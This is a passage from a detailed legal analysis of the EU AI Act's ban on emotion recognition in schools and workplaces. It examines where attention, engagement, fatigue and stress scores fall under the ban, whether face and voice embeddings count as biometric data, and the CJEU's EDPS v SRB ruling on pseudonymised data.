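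Anyone watching can check whether a person smiled, but they have to infer that the person is happy. Barrett and her colleagues criticised this inference from facial movement to feeling, and the exclusion for expressions does not cover it. Under the recital, expressions no longer fall outside the rules once they are "used for identifying or inferring emotions". The Commission also counts it as emotion recognition when a system infers from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy.

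Suppose a school's software counts each pupil's smiles. The count alone is outside the ban. If the software displays "enjoying the lesson" when a pupil smiles more than ten times in a lesson, it infers an emotion. Replacing the message with a statement in the manual that frequent smiling indicates enjoyment would make little difference, because the company would still be selling the smile count as a measure of an emotion. The case is less clear when a teacher receives only the count, without that guidance, and decides that the pupil must be happy. The teacher is then using an expression to infer an emotion, as the recital requires, but the ban concerns AI systems that infer emotions, not people who do.

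EPIC (2024), a privacy research centre in Washington, warned the Dutch authority that companies would use the exclusion as a loophole. Its example was Retorio, whose software coaches customer service employees. According to EPIC, Retorio says the Act does not apply because its software is simply "checking facial expressions". But the software also suggests to employees which emotions others may see in their faces. EPIC considers this emotion recognition, and asked the authority to confirm that the ban covers every system that has the effect of identifying or inferring emotions.

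Retorio could argue that it predicts how a face looks to others, which is not the same as what the person feels. But emotion recognition systems usually do this too, because developers train them on faces that other people have labelled. If the distinction exempted Retorio, it would also exempt much of the industry.

The Commission comes close to EPIC's position in a footnote, where it suggests that a system on the market may meet this condition if it is "capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, that would include almost any general multimodal model sold to a school. But the Commission does not develop the idea, and the definition in Article 3(39) refers to a system's purpose.

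### Fatigue, boredom, mood and stress

Software that concludes a pupil is tired because they yawn and lean on one hand is reporting a physical state, so it falls outside the ban. Recital 18 mentions systems that monitor pilots and drivers to prevent accidents, but only as examples, introduced by the words "including, for example". The Commission's list of out-of-scope systems includes those that infer fatigue and does not require them to have a safety purpose.

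Software that concludes from the same yawn that the pupil is bored does infer an emotion. The Commission states that an employer may not use AI devices to measure employees' boredom unless a lack of concentration would be dangerous, for example when they operate dangerous machines. The same software would therefore have fallen under the ban if the developer who watched the clips of yawning pupils had happened to call their group "bored" instead of "tired".

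The Act does not explain how to check whether a "fatigue" score really measures fatigue. An authority could look at what makes the score change. Fatigue should increase after a short night or towards the end of a long day. A score that rises whenever the lesson becomes dull and drops when the bell rings looks much more like boredom. The Commission's remark about attitudes suggests that calling it fatigue would not protect the provider. Researchers do not always separate fatigue from emotion as the Act does. Zhao and colleagues included fatigue among their five categories of academic emotion, along with enjoyment and confusion. A product that reported all five would still be covered because of the other four.

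The Act has no rule for moods, which people usually understand as longer-lasting than emotions and less clearly directed at anything. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that it is unclear whether the ban includes mood detection. The ban probably does include it when the system assesses an individual, because happiness and sadness, both on the recital's list, can describe a mood as easily as a brief feeling, and because a provider could otherwise avoid the ban by averaging its results over an hour.

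Whether measuring the mood of a whole class counts as inferring emotions depends on how the system works. The Commission places crowd monitoring outside the ban when it analyses "the general noise and mood level" of a place, because the system does not infer any particular person's emotions. But if the system looks for many angry faces, the Commission accepts that it infers individuals' emotions. A classroom display based on the noise level would therefore be allowed. A display that reads every face would probably not be, even if it shows the teacher only the class average. The Commission also considers it prohibited to monitor a work team's emotional tone by inferring emotions from the voices and images in its video calls.

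Stress could be either a physical state or an emotion. It changes the heart rate and other bodily functions, but it also feels unpleasant and is closely related to anxiety. Werner reports that respondents in the Dutch consultation were unsure whether the ban covers stress detection. The Commission discusses stress only when it explains the medical and safety exception, which it says does not cover general monitoring of stress levels at work. It says the same about systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in education. This position makes sense only if all these systems infer emotions, since otherwise the ban would not apply and they would need no exception. The Dutch authority apparently agrees about stress, since Security Management's article on one of its reports, *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*, gives a smartwatch that measures stress as an example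 of emotion recognition.

Another passage gives providers some room to disagree. In it, the Commission objects to measuring anxiety "based on measured stress levels", as if stress were a bodily measurement and anxiety the emotion inferred from it. Under this wording, a provider would have a good case that a wristband showing only a student's heart rate does not infer an emotion. The case would be much weaker if the wristband displayed "exam stress: high", because running up the stairs could produce the same heart rate, but the label attributes it to the student's state of mind.

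### Raised voices, violence and cheating

Recital 18 lists a raised voice among the expressions that a system may detect. An alarm that responds to shouting is therefore outside the ban, unless it also reports that the person shouting is angry.

Real products tend to use words that could describe either a behaviour or an emotion. EPIC describes microphones that American schools have installed to detect "aggression", which can mean a way of behaving or a hostile feeling. When the news organisation ProPublica tested one of these detectors in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. The errors suggest that the detector responded to rough, high-pitched sounds, whatever the cause. Its maker could therefore argue that the product only detects a certain kind of noise. But the school bought it to find out which students were hostile, and the product presents the noise to staff as a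 sign of hostility. The Commission also discusses systems that recognise aggressive behaviour at stadiums in its section on emotion recognition, and assumes that they infer emotions. In a school, such a product would probably have to rely on the safety exception.

In one example, the Commission classifies inferring from voice or gestures "that a student is furious and about to become violent" as emotion recognition. Fury is a form of anger, so inferring it is enough for that classification. It is unclear from this example whether a system that predicted only the violence would also count. The Future of Privacy Forum notes this gap and suggests that "about to become violent" may describe an intention, or the moment at which an emotion turns into action.

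A system that predicts violence may infer neither an emotion nor an intention. People sometimes become violent without having intended to, and software can predict a blow from a raised fist in the same way as it predicts where a ball will land. If a system that reports only "violence likely" infers anger to produce its warning, the ban covers it, subject to the safety exception. If it infers an intention, whether the ban applies depends on the dispute between the Commission and the Forum. If it only extrapolates a movement, it is probably not an emotion recognition system. The warning is the same in each case, so an authority would have to examine how the system produced it.

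The Commission allows schools and universities to use eye tracking in online exams, for example to detect unauthorised material, because following a student's gaze does not identify or infer emotions. If the institution also uses the system to detect emotional arousal or anxiousness, the ban applies. The Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that monitors a test and identifies emotions only as a secondary function, but in the Commission's view it does.

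Looking at hidden notes is conduct that has already happened, whereas an output such as "likely to cheat: 80 per cent", calculated from a student's face before anything has happened, is a claim about an intention. Such an output is illegal on the Commission's reading of the ban. On the Forum's reading it is high-risk but allowed, unless the system based the figure on a finding that the student looked nervous. However, when the Commission explains why eye tracking is permitted, it mentions only that the software infers no emotions. If the ban also covered intentions, one would expect the Commission to say that the software does not infer those either.

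Commercial exam software often avoids all of these terms. EPIC describes a product called Respondus, which analyses students' head and body movements during online tests and flags some movements as "suspicious". This label can mean that the student turned towards something off camera, which is a visible movement, or that the student moved the way nervous or dishonest people supposedly do. EPIC reports that such systems tend to flag disabled and neurodivergent students because they move or express themselves differently from the majority.

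## Whether attention and engagement count as emotions

Latent-feature systems for schools mostly report attention or engagement, neither of which is among the eleven emotions listed in Recital 18. If attention and engagement are emotions, a system that infers them from pupils' faces does what the ban forbids, whatever labels its maker used. If they are not, an authority would have to show that the system infers some other emotion, such as boredom, to produce its score.

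### What researchers mean by engagement

Education researchers usually divide engagement into three parts (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022, *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement*). Behavioural engagement is what a student does, such as attending, taking part and staying on task. Affective or emotional engagement consists of reactions such as excitement. Cognitive engagement is the student's investment in learning and willingness to take on challenges. A pupil who copies from the board while thinking about football is engaged only behaviourally, while one who stares out of the window may be cognitively engaged, for example by working hard on a proof.

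Engagement has several parts, and only emotional engagement is clearly an emotion. Staying on task resembles the visible movements that Recital 18 excludes, and willingness to take on challenges is closer to an attitude or an intention. Whether a school may use an engagement score could therefore depend on which part the score measures, and the people who build the training data often do not say which part that is.

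Khan and colleagues examined 30 datasets for measuring engagement in virtual learning. Most treated engagement as a single thing without explaining its parts. Some covered only emotional engagement, others only behaviour, and one treated mind-wandering as a lack of cognitive engagement. Raters judged anything from a single image to a whole session, on scales ranging from two categories to continuous values. Many raters were untrained students or crowdworkers, and in one dataset nobody told them how to interpret "engagement". Very few datasets used a scale that psychologists had validated. The review was not systematic and left out ordinary classrooms, but its findings give little reason to think that two products with an "engagement" score measure the same thing.

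In some datasets, the engagement label includes an emotional judgement. One dataset gives students who show behavioural but not emotional engagement a lower level than students who show both. A prediction head trained on those labels outputs only a number, but to separate the top level from the one below, it must detect signs of emotion or something correlated with them. Under an annotation procedure called HELP, observers record whether a student is on task and, separately, whether the student is satisfied, bored or confused. A rule then combines the two records into "engaged" or "not engaged". Recital 18 lists satisfaction as an emotion, but a developer who downloads only the final labels would not see that it had been recorded.

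### The labels in DAiSEE and DIPSER

The standard test dataset for this task treats engagement as an emotional matter. Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *DAiSEE*, filmed 112 students in places such as dormitories and libraries while they watched one educational and one recreational video. Crowdworkers rated ten-second clips, from very low to very high, for four "affective states": engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. Boredom was generally high when engagement was low, and low when engagement was high. A later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025), describes DAiSEE as a resource for emotion recognition. "Affective state" is broader than "emotion", but a company that trained its prediction head on DAiSEE's engagement ratings could not safely say that it had used no emotion labels.

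The ratings are not very reliable. Ten people rated each clip, and the researchers removed raters who disagreed too much with panels of psychologists. The remaining ratings, once combined, matched the psychologists' on 70 per cent of the clips that the panels had judged, but this overstates the agreement because the same panels had decided which raters stayed. About 94 per cent of the 9,068 clips in the final collection show high or very high engagement. When Gupta and colleagues trained a network to tell engaged students from the rest, it was right 94.6 per cent of the time, about as often as a program that called every student engaged would be.

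*DIPSER*, first released in 2025, separates attention from emotion more clearly. Marquez-Carpintero, Suescun-Ferrandiz and colleagues (2026) filmed students at the University of Alicante in nine kinds of session, from lectures to robotics. Four experts and the students themselves rated attention from 1 to 5 on a published scale for "visible engagement". They recorded emotion separately, choosing from nine categories that include enjoyment, anxiety and boredom.

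This dataset separates attention from emotion better than most earlier ones, but not completely. The raters judged both from the same images, so a student who looked bored could easily get a lower attention score. When students rated themselves and recorded fewer than three changes of attention or emotion in a session, the researchers asked for new ratings until there were at least three. A student who had listened calmly for the full five minutes therefore had no way to report it. The researchers describe validation checks on clocks, cameras and file formats but give no figure for how often the raters agreed.

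### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's Guidelines contain several examples relevant to attention and engagement. The Commission does not discuss them together, but they are easier to judge side by side.

| What the school's system does | Result | How the Commission describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Infers students' interest and attention | Banned | An "emotion recognition AI system" |
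| Assesses motivation or satisfaction with learning | Banned | "Emotion recognition" |
| Tracks gaze in an online exam | Outside the ban | Does not identify or infer emotions |
| Tracks gaze and also detects arousal or anxiousness | Banned | Detects emotions |
| Notices students talking to each other in an online lecture | Outside the ban | Does not infer emotions |
| Notices such talk and also detects arousal, anxiousness or interest | Banned | Detects emotions |

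The Commission names interest as an emotion, alongside anxiousness, when it discusses students who talk during a lecture, but it never names attention as one. Its example about attention starts from a school "using an emotion recognition AI system", so a company that sells an attention monitor cannot use the example to determine whether its product is such a system. The company can conclude only that, if the product is one, schools may not use it to infer attention.

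The example has two possible readings. The Commission may regard attention as an emotion, so that any system inferring it from biometric data is an emotion recognition system. Or it may mean a system that first detects emotions and then infers attention from them, for instance by treating surprised and amused faces as attentive. On the second reading, software that infers attention directly from gaze would be outside the ban.

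The broad reading has some support elsewhere in the Guidelines. The Commission lists monitoring learners' attention among the uses of emotion recognition, and its passage on workers' boredom describes the danger as a "lack of concentration". But the list shows only how people use the technology, and a school could use emotion recognition to monitor attention even if attention is not an emotion.

The gaze example does not settle the matter for providers either. The Commission counts eye tracking among behavioural biometrics, so it must have left exam software outside the ban because gaze direction is not an emotion. (The Act does treat exam monitoring as high-risk.) A company could rely on this reasoning if its "attention score" were only the share of the lesson that a pupil spends looking at the screen. However, the exam software in the example is used to detect forbidden notes, which are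 objects in the room. Using the same eye movements to report whether a pupil is concentrating on the lesson requires an inference about the pupil's mental state.

Germany's Federal Network Agency avoids the circularity by leaving out the words that cause it. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* lists "An AI system that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers" as an example of a banned system. The agency cannot mean this quite literally, because the same page limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, while the example's wording would cover a gaze tracker and even software that counts mouse clicks. The agency also says that it based the overview on the Guidelines, so the line may be a shortened version of the Commission's example rather than a separate legal opinion. A company selling attention monitors in Germany should still expect opposition.

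### Is attention an inner state that the ban protects?

A provider could argue that attention is not an emotion in the ordinary sense of the word. Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) write in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* that educational research commonly treats attention as a cognitive matter, the extent to which students focus on learning activities. Someone can follow a lecture closely while happy, furious or in no particular mood. Visible signs of attention, such as a head turned towards the board, also closely resemble the movements that Recital 18 excludes. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met, and that this confines it to very specific cases. A court that agrees may be reluctant to read "emotions" to include concentration.

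Kupiec reads the ban more broadly. He lists "attentive" alongside "frustrated" among the fixed categories into which software translates ambiguous cues. In his view, the law prevents institutions from using students' inner states in their decisions, and he warns against accepting exam monitoring tools as harmless "behavioural analytics". Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also counts systems that monitor workers' attention and concentration as emotion recognition.

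Kupiec's principle explains well why attention monitoring is troubling, but it covers more than the Act does. Pain and fatigue are also inner states, and the recital excludes both. The legal question is therefore whether attention is an emotion, and the provider, who says it is not, has the stronger argument.

A camera cannot measure concentration directly, so a score based on video must depend on things like gaze, posture and facial expression. According to earlier work cited by Fragkiadakis and colleagues, visible facial behaviour offers little insight into cognitive engagement. Among the commercial products that Gupta and colleagues examined in 2016, one from SightCorp determined engagement from gaze alone. Another, Affdex, tracked points on the face and related them to emotional and cognitive states, and it sometimes rated people as attentive when their eyes were closed. If attention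 is not an emotion, there is a good argument that SightCorp's method falls outside the ban, but not Affdex's, because Affdex infers emotions from faces, whatever the final score is called.

It is harder to argue that interest is not an emotion than to argue the same of attention, because the Commission has named interest as an emotion and being interested in something ordinarily includes a feeling about it. Whether engagement counts as an emotion depends on how the word is used, since it can refer to behaviour, thought, feeling or a mixture.

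### Two systems from 2026

In *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, Li (2026) trained a classroom system on the DAiSEE ratings to report engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. The Commission treats boredom as an emotion, and frustration is close to anger, so a school in the EU could hardly use the system without changes.

The design would still be a problem if a company sold a version that displayed only engagement. Li's encoder was trained on faces with emotion labels, and it gives each image a probability for each of six emotions and a neutral expression. Li discards anger, fear and sadness, which the encoder recognises poorly, and the system calculates all four results from the remaining numbers, for disgust, happiness, surprise and neutrality. Further training may have changed what these numbers represent, but the engagement score still starts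 from named emotions, as in the three-number example, where one company's software first calculated boredom and confusion.

The system also missed most of the clips showing some confusion or frustration, recognising 42.9 per cent of the former and 15.3 per cent of the latter. Li reports that it had the best average F1 of eleven methods, 47.70 per cent, but the four F1 scores listed for it average 39.58 per cent, which would rank it fifth. A trial with ten students in one classroom session used a different model. An experienced instructor found that model's engagement and boredom curves interpretable, but nobody has yet compared them with human ratings.

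The attention estimator that Fragkiadakis and colleagues built from the DIPSER recordings is much closer to the webcam system. Once a second, CLIP turns an image of the student's face into an embedding of 768 numbers. Another model combines ten seconds of these embeddings with heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch to estimate attention on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on the average of the experts' attention scores and left out DIPSER's emotion labels, so it is fully a latent-feature system.

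For nine students whose recordings were not used in training, the system's estimates were wrong by 0.283 points on average. Giving every student the average score from the training data would have produced an error of 0.312, so the system reduced the error by only about 9 per cent. The error was 0.287 with the face images alone and 0.313 with the smartwatch data alone, so almost all of the improvement came from the face images.

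The researchers also left out the students' self-ratings, the only ratings based on direct knowledge of what the students were thinking. The estimator therefore predicts how attentive a student looks to an expert, which helps a provider who wants to describe the product as a measure of visible behaviour. That description would be more convincing if somebody had shown that the score follows gaze and posture. CLIP's embeddings also contain information about emotional expressions, and the experiments compared faces with smartwatches, not gaze with expression. The estimator may be lawful on a narrow reading of the ban, but it fits the German agency's example exactly.

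### From "eyes on screen" to "interested"

The outputs of a system used in schools can range from statements that anyone in the room could check to statements about what a pupil feels.

| Output | What it claims | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Eyes on screen: 70 per cent" | Where the pupil looked | Outside |
| "On task" | What the pupil was doing | Outside, if it depends only on behaviour |
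| "Attention: 3 out of 5" | How focused the pupil is | Disputed |
| "Engagement: 65" | Whatever the raters understood by engagement | Depends on the labels and on what drives the score |
| "Motivated" | Why, or how willingly, the pupil works | Covered in the Commission's view |
| "Interested" | How the pupil feels about the lesson | Covered |

A product can move along this scale without any change to its software. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Act leaves unclear whether the system or the person using it must infer the emotion. As with the smile count, a provider that reports only "eyes on screen: 30 per cent" therefore has a reasonable defence. It would lose much of that defence if it printed "low interest" beside every figure under 40 per cent.

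The webcam system's score of 0 to 100 falls somewhere between a measure of behaviour and a measure of emotion, and the most useful evidence about it may be the instructions given to its raters. If the company asked them to reward pupils who looked at the screen and answered questions, it can argue that the score measures behaviour. If it asked them to look for enthusiasm, they were judging emotions even though they wrote down only numbers. If it gave them no instructions, it does not know what the score measures.

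## Whether an embedding is biometric data

Even if its engagement score measures an emotion, the company behind the webcam system can still argue that the score isn't based on biometric data, because the software calculates it from an embedding, a list of numbers that identifies nobody. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, so this defence would succeed if embeddings are not biometric data.

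### Two definitions of the same term

The AI Act defines biometric data in Article 3(34). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has its own definition in Article 4(14).

| Element | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Required | Required |
| Results from specific technical processing | Required | Required |
| Relates to physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics | Required | Required |
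| Allows or confirms the person's unique identification | Not required | Required |
| Examples given | Facial images, fingerprint data | The same |

Suppose software counts how often a pupil blinks in a video and stores the count beside the pupil's name. The count is personal data about bodily behaviour, obtained through technical processing, so it is biometric data under the AI Act. It is not biometric data under the GDPR, because many people blink at the same rate and the count can't identify the pupil without the name.

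The Future of Privacy Forum points out that when the Hungarian authority ruled against Budapest Bank for analysing emotions in recorded voices, it treated the data derived from the voices as ordinary personal data under the GDPR rather than biometric data. Under the AI Act's definition, the same data would very probably be biometric.

Recital 14 of the AI Act makes it less certain that the Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently. According to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, the Act's notion of biometric data should be interpreted "in light of" the notion in the GDPR and two related laws. In footnote 160 of the Guidelines, however, the Commission treats the two definitions as separate. It notes that the AI Act's definition omits the GDPR's wording about unique identification, and concludes that the GDPR's definition applies under data protection rules.

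The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded the recital. If the GDPR's definition applied, the ban would not cover systems that infer emotions from faces or voices but cannot uniquely identify people. The Forum wants this clarified because unique identification is a hard standard to meet.

The Commission has the better argument. Its original 2021 proposal included the identification requirement, and the legislature removed it. Using a recital to restore it would undo that choice. Recital 14 also mentions categorising people and recognising emotions as uses of biometric data, alongside identification. Where the legislature wanted identification to matter, it could say so in the specific rule. For example, the Act's ban on mass scraping of facial images covers only databases for facial recognition, so the Commission treats collections used to train AI models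 without identifying anyone as outside the ban. Kindt's *EU Biometric Data Regulation, Part 2* also describes the AI Act's definition as distinct. Recital 14 can still guide the elements that the two definitions share, such as what counts as specific technical processing.

### Why text is outside and typing inside

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission limits the prohibition to emotions inferred from biometric data in paragraph 245 of the Guidelines, based on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Recital 44 supports this reading because its warning about discrimination and intrusion concerns emotions inferred from biometric data. A court could still read the article literally and apply it to software that infers emotions from pupils' essays.

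The Commission interprets the ban as not covering analysis of what a text says, because written content is not biometric data. Its example is a system that infers emotions from an article to determine the article's style or tone. The same reasoning applies to a pupil's homework or chat messages.

The Commission counts keystrokes, gait, voice, eye tracking and heartbeats as behavioural biometrics, and considers it prohibited to infer emotions from them in schools. The same goes for facial expressions, posture and movements. If a pupil types "I hate fractions", a homework app may look for frustration in the sentence but not in the rhythm of the keystrokes. Kupiec adds that clothing and hairstyles, sometimes called soft biometrics, usually do not count as biometric data on their own.

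Horiuchi criticises rules that depend on the source of the data. In one of his examples, an employer receives a score that marks an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score could come from a device that records brain signals or from the applicant's old online posts. The employer uses it the same way either way, but different laws may apply, so a company can avoid the stricter one by changing the input. A school could similarly replace voice analysis with chat analysis and give teachers the same reports about pupils.

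Text is not obviously more reliable than faces either, though the evidence here concerns personality rather than emotion. Horiuchi cites a study in which two language models estimated personality traits from people's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of only .29 with those people's self-reports, where 1 would be perfect.

The best defence of the exclusion is that pupils choose what they write but can hardly keep their faces still for a whole lesson. Horiuchi himself accepts that the source of the data can justify stricter duties, for instance when continuous monitoring is hard to refuse. This explains why the law might regulate cameras more strictly than essays, but not why the ban should exclude essays entirely.

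### Applying the definition to an embedding

Kupiec answers the webcam company's defence. He writes that a school's system falls under the ban if it uses embeddings of faces, voices or eye movements to sort people into categories, even if the school says it identifies nobody. The system must still infer an emotion. His point about identification follows from the AI Act's definition, but it does not settle whether an embedding meets the other three elements.

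Technical processing is the easiest element to show. The webcam system isolates each face and runs it through an encoder. The Commission describes a similar operation in discussing a facial recognition company that turns facial features into "mathematical representations". An ordinary recording of a lesson, by contrast, is probably not biometric data, because filming a room involves no special processing of anybody's features.

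The provider could object that a general encoder such as CLIP processes images of cats and cars in the same way, so its processing is not specific to people. This objection is weak if the system gives the encoder only faces. It is stronger if the system encodes the whole scene, as CLIP-CAER partly does, because a phone on a desk is not a bodily characteristic. Even then, the embedding will usually reflect the student's posture too. A tester could blur the students in the images to see whether the results depend on them.

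An embedding of a face or voice also relates to bodily or behavioural characteristics, because its numbers come from the shape and movement of the face or the sound of the voice, and change when those change. The definition does not require that anyone can interpret the data, so it does not matter if nobody can say what a particular number stands for. The numbers also reflect lighting and background noise, but lighting affects many facial images too, and the definition expressly gives facial images as an example of biometric data.

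### Whether deleting the recording makes the embedding anonymous

The provider can more easily contest the remaining requirement, that the embedding be personal data. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition of personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Anonymous information is not personal data and so cannot be biometric data. A provider might argue that its embeddings are anonymous because it deletes each recording immediately and keeps only the embeddings, from which no human could recognise a pupil.

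In the webcam system, the pupil has logged in and the software places the score beside the pupil's name, so the embedding belongs to a known person when the software makes its inference. The later deletion may affect whether the company's archive is anonymous, but it cannot change what data the inference was based on.

A company could try to avoid this by dividing the information between itself and the school. The school's computers would create the embeddings and send them to the company under random codes. The company would return a score for each code, and only the school would have the key that matches codes to names. This is called pseudonymisation.

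The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, examined such an arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments, labelled with codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the Board should have told the former shareholders and creditors about this. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025, according to its *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

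According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court ruled that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, and that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the data's status for the recipient depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, calls this a relative approach, because the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

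The company that receives coded embeddings could therefore argue that it handles no personal data, and so no biometric data. For the school, which holds the key, the embeddings clearly remain personal. The ruling does not settle whose point of view counts under the AI Act. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system by whether it works from people's biometric data, and does not require that the provider be able to identify those people. The school also uses the complete system, including the step that turns codes back into names. It would be odd if the company could lawfully sell the school a product for a use that is unlawful for the school.

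The company would also have to show that it cannot identify the pupils. Someone who has the encoder can run a pupil's photograph through it and search for the closest embedding on file, even though each embedding looks like an anonymous list of numbers to a person. This still works after the lesson recording is deleted, because the search doesn't use the recording.

A face can sometimes be reconstructed from its embedding. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao and colleagues trained a neural network to turn embeddings from FaceNet, a face recognition encoder, back into pictures. They tested the pictures on a face recognition system set to wrongly match only one in 1,000 pairs of different people. The system matched 95 per cent of the reconstructions to the original photograph, and 58 per cent to a different photograph of the same person.

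General encoders also retain information about identity, although they were not built to recognise people. Radford, Kim and colleagues, who introduced CLIP in 2021, reported that it matched 59.2 per cent of celebrity photographs to the right name from a list of 100, and 43.3 per cent from a list of 1,000. Those names were probably in CLIP's training captions, unlike the names of ordinary pupils. The evidence for voices is more relevant. In *SUPERB* (2021), Yang, Chi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of unmodified speech encoders to tell 1,251 speakers apart. It identified the right speaker 81.4 per cent of the time with a small version of the HuBERT encoder and 90.3 per cent with a large one. The classifier needed labelled recordings of every speaker, but a school can collect those in a week if its pupils log in.

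These experiments are several years old, and encoders and image generators have improved greatly since, so the figures may well understate what is possible now. The results also weaken the argument from Recital 14, because even if the GDPR's definition governed the ban, an embedding that software can use to pick out one speaker among 1,251 arguably allows unique identification, whether or not the product uses it for that.

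The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a similarly strict view of AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract the training data or obtain them through queries must be insignificant, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. The opinion concerns people whose data were used to train a model, such as the students in the company's training videos, and not the embeddings of later users. If an authority applied the same standard to stored embeddings, deleting the videos would not be enough, and the company would need tests showing that attempts at identification fail.

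### The proposal to redefine personal data

The Commission wants to write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR. Its November 2025 proposal shares the name Digital Omnibus with the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026, but is separate from them. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. According to the wording quoted in IAPP's *EDPB, EDPS detail concerns over personal data definition in joint opinion*, it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. A contributed analysis, IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, notes that the change would also have consequences for the AI Act.

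In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the proposal's new definition of personal data, which the EDPS said would conflict with the Court's case law and "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In July, Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft the European Parliament's position, also said that the current definition should stay (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

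The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add provisions on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They also want to add new wording on when a person counts as identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

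Such additions could achieve part of what the Commission wanted. According to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, a draft of 3 September left the general definition unchanged but stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. An earlier Council of the EU paper proposed a new Article 29a that would set out how to judge identifiability and have the EDPB issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the October agreement leaves the definition only ostensibly unchanged. The present definition still applies, because negotiations cannot begin until Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

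The outcome would matter most to a supplier that receives only coded embeddings. It would make little difference to the webcam system, because that system shows each score beside a name.

### Hard cases

Overwriting each embedding after a few milliseconds, as soon as the prediction head has used it, reduces the risk of leaks and later misuse but does not remove a system from the ban. The definition of biometric data contains no minimum storage time, and the system has already based its score on the embedding. British judges faced a similar argument in 2019, when a man challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The software deleted the data of people who were not on a watchlist almost immediately, but the court held that the police had still processed their biometric data. The judgment does not bind EU authorities, although it applied rules derived from EU law.

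Class averages are more difficult, because the order of the calculation may matter in law even when it makes no difference to the result. Take the direct formula from the earlier example, engagement = 1 - z1 - z2 + 0.5·z3, and two pupils:

- Pupil A: z = (0.8, -0.2, 0.5), engagement = 0.65
- Pupil B: z = (0.2, 0.1, 0.4), engagement = 0.90
- Average of the two scores: 0.775

The system could instead average the embeddings first, which gives (0.5, -0.05, 0.45), and apply the formula once. The result is again 1 - 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.775. The two methods give the same result for any prediction head that only multiplies the embedding's numbers by fixed weights and adds them up.

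Both versions process an embedding of each pupil's face, so both use biometric data. But the second version never calculates a score for an individual, and the ban concerns the emotions "of a natural person". The Future of Privacy Forum reads the definition of an emotion recognition system as covering individuals but not groups. A provider that averages before scoring therefore has a serious argument that the ban doesn't apply, because its system makes no inference about any one pupil, not because the data isn't biometric.

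An average can also reveal individual scores. Suppose a class of 25 has an average of exactly 70, one pupil leaves the room, and the average of the other 24 is exactly 71. If nobody else's score has changed, the absent pupil's was 25 × 70 - 24 × 71 = 46. Rounding makes this much harder, because the answer could be wrong by almost 25 points if the display rounds both averages to whole numbers.

Whether the text exclusion covers a transcript depends largely on what the transcript records. Software can transcribe a pupil's speech, convert the text into an embedding and predict engagement from the embedding. Producing the transcript requires technical processing of a voice, but a plain transcript contains only the pupil's words, not the tone, pitch or speed of their speech, so it should fall under the exclusion. If the software also records pauses, sighs and hesitations, the transcript preserves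 some of how the pupil spoke, and applying the exclusion becomes hard to defend.

An embedding of a transcript can still be personal data. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts (roughly two dozen words) word for word from their embeddings. If a pupil said, "My name is Anna and I don't understand this," an embedding of the sentence could reveal who was speaking without being biometric data.

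Many systems combine words and voice. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, predicted changes in speakers' emotional states from embeddings produced by unchanged encoders. Some versions used only text embeddings, and others added voice embeddings. On the Commission's reading, a school version that used only text would fall outside the ban. Adding the voice would bring in biometric data.

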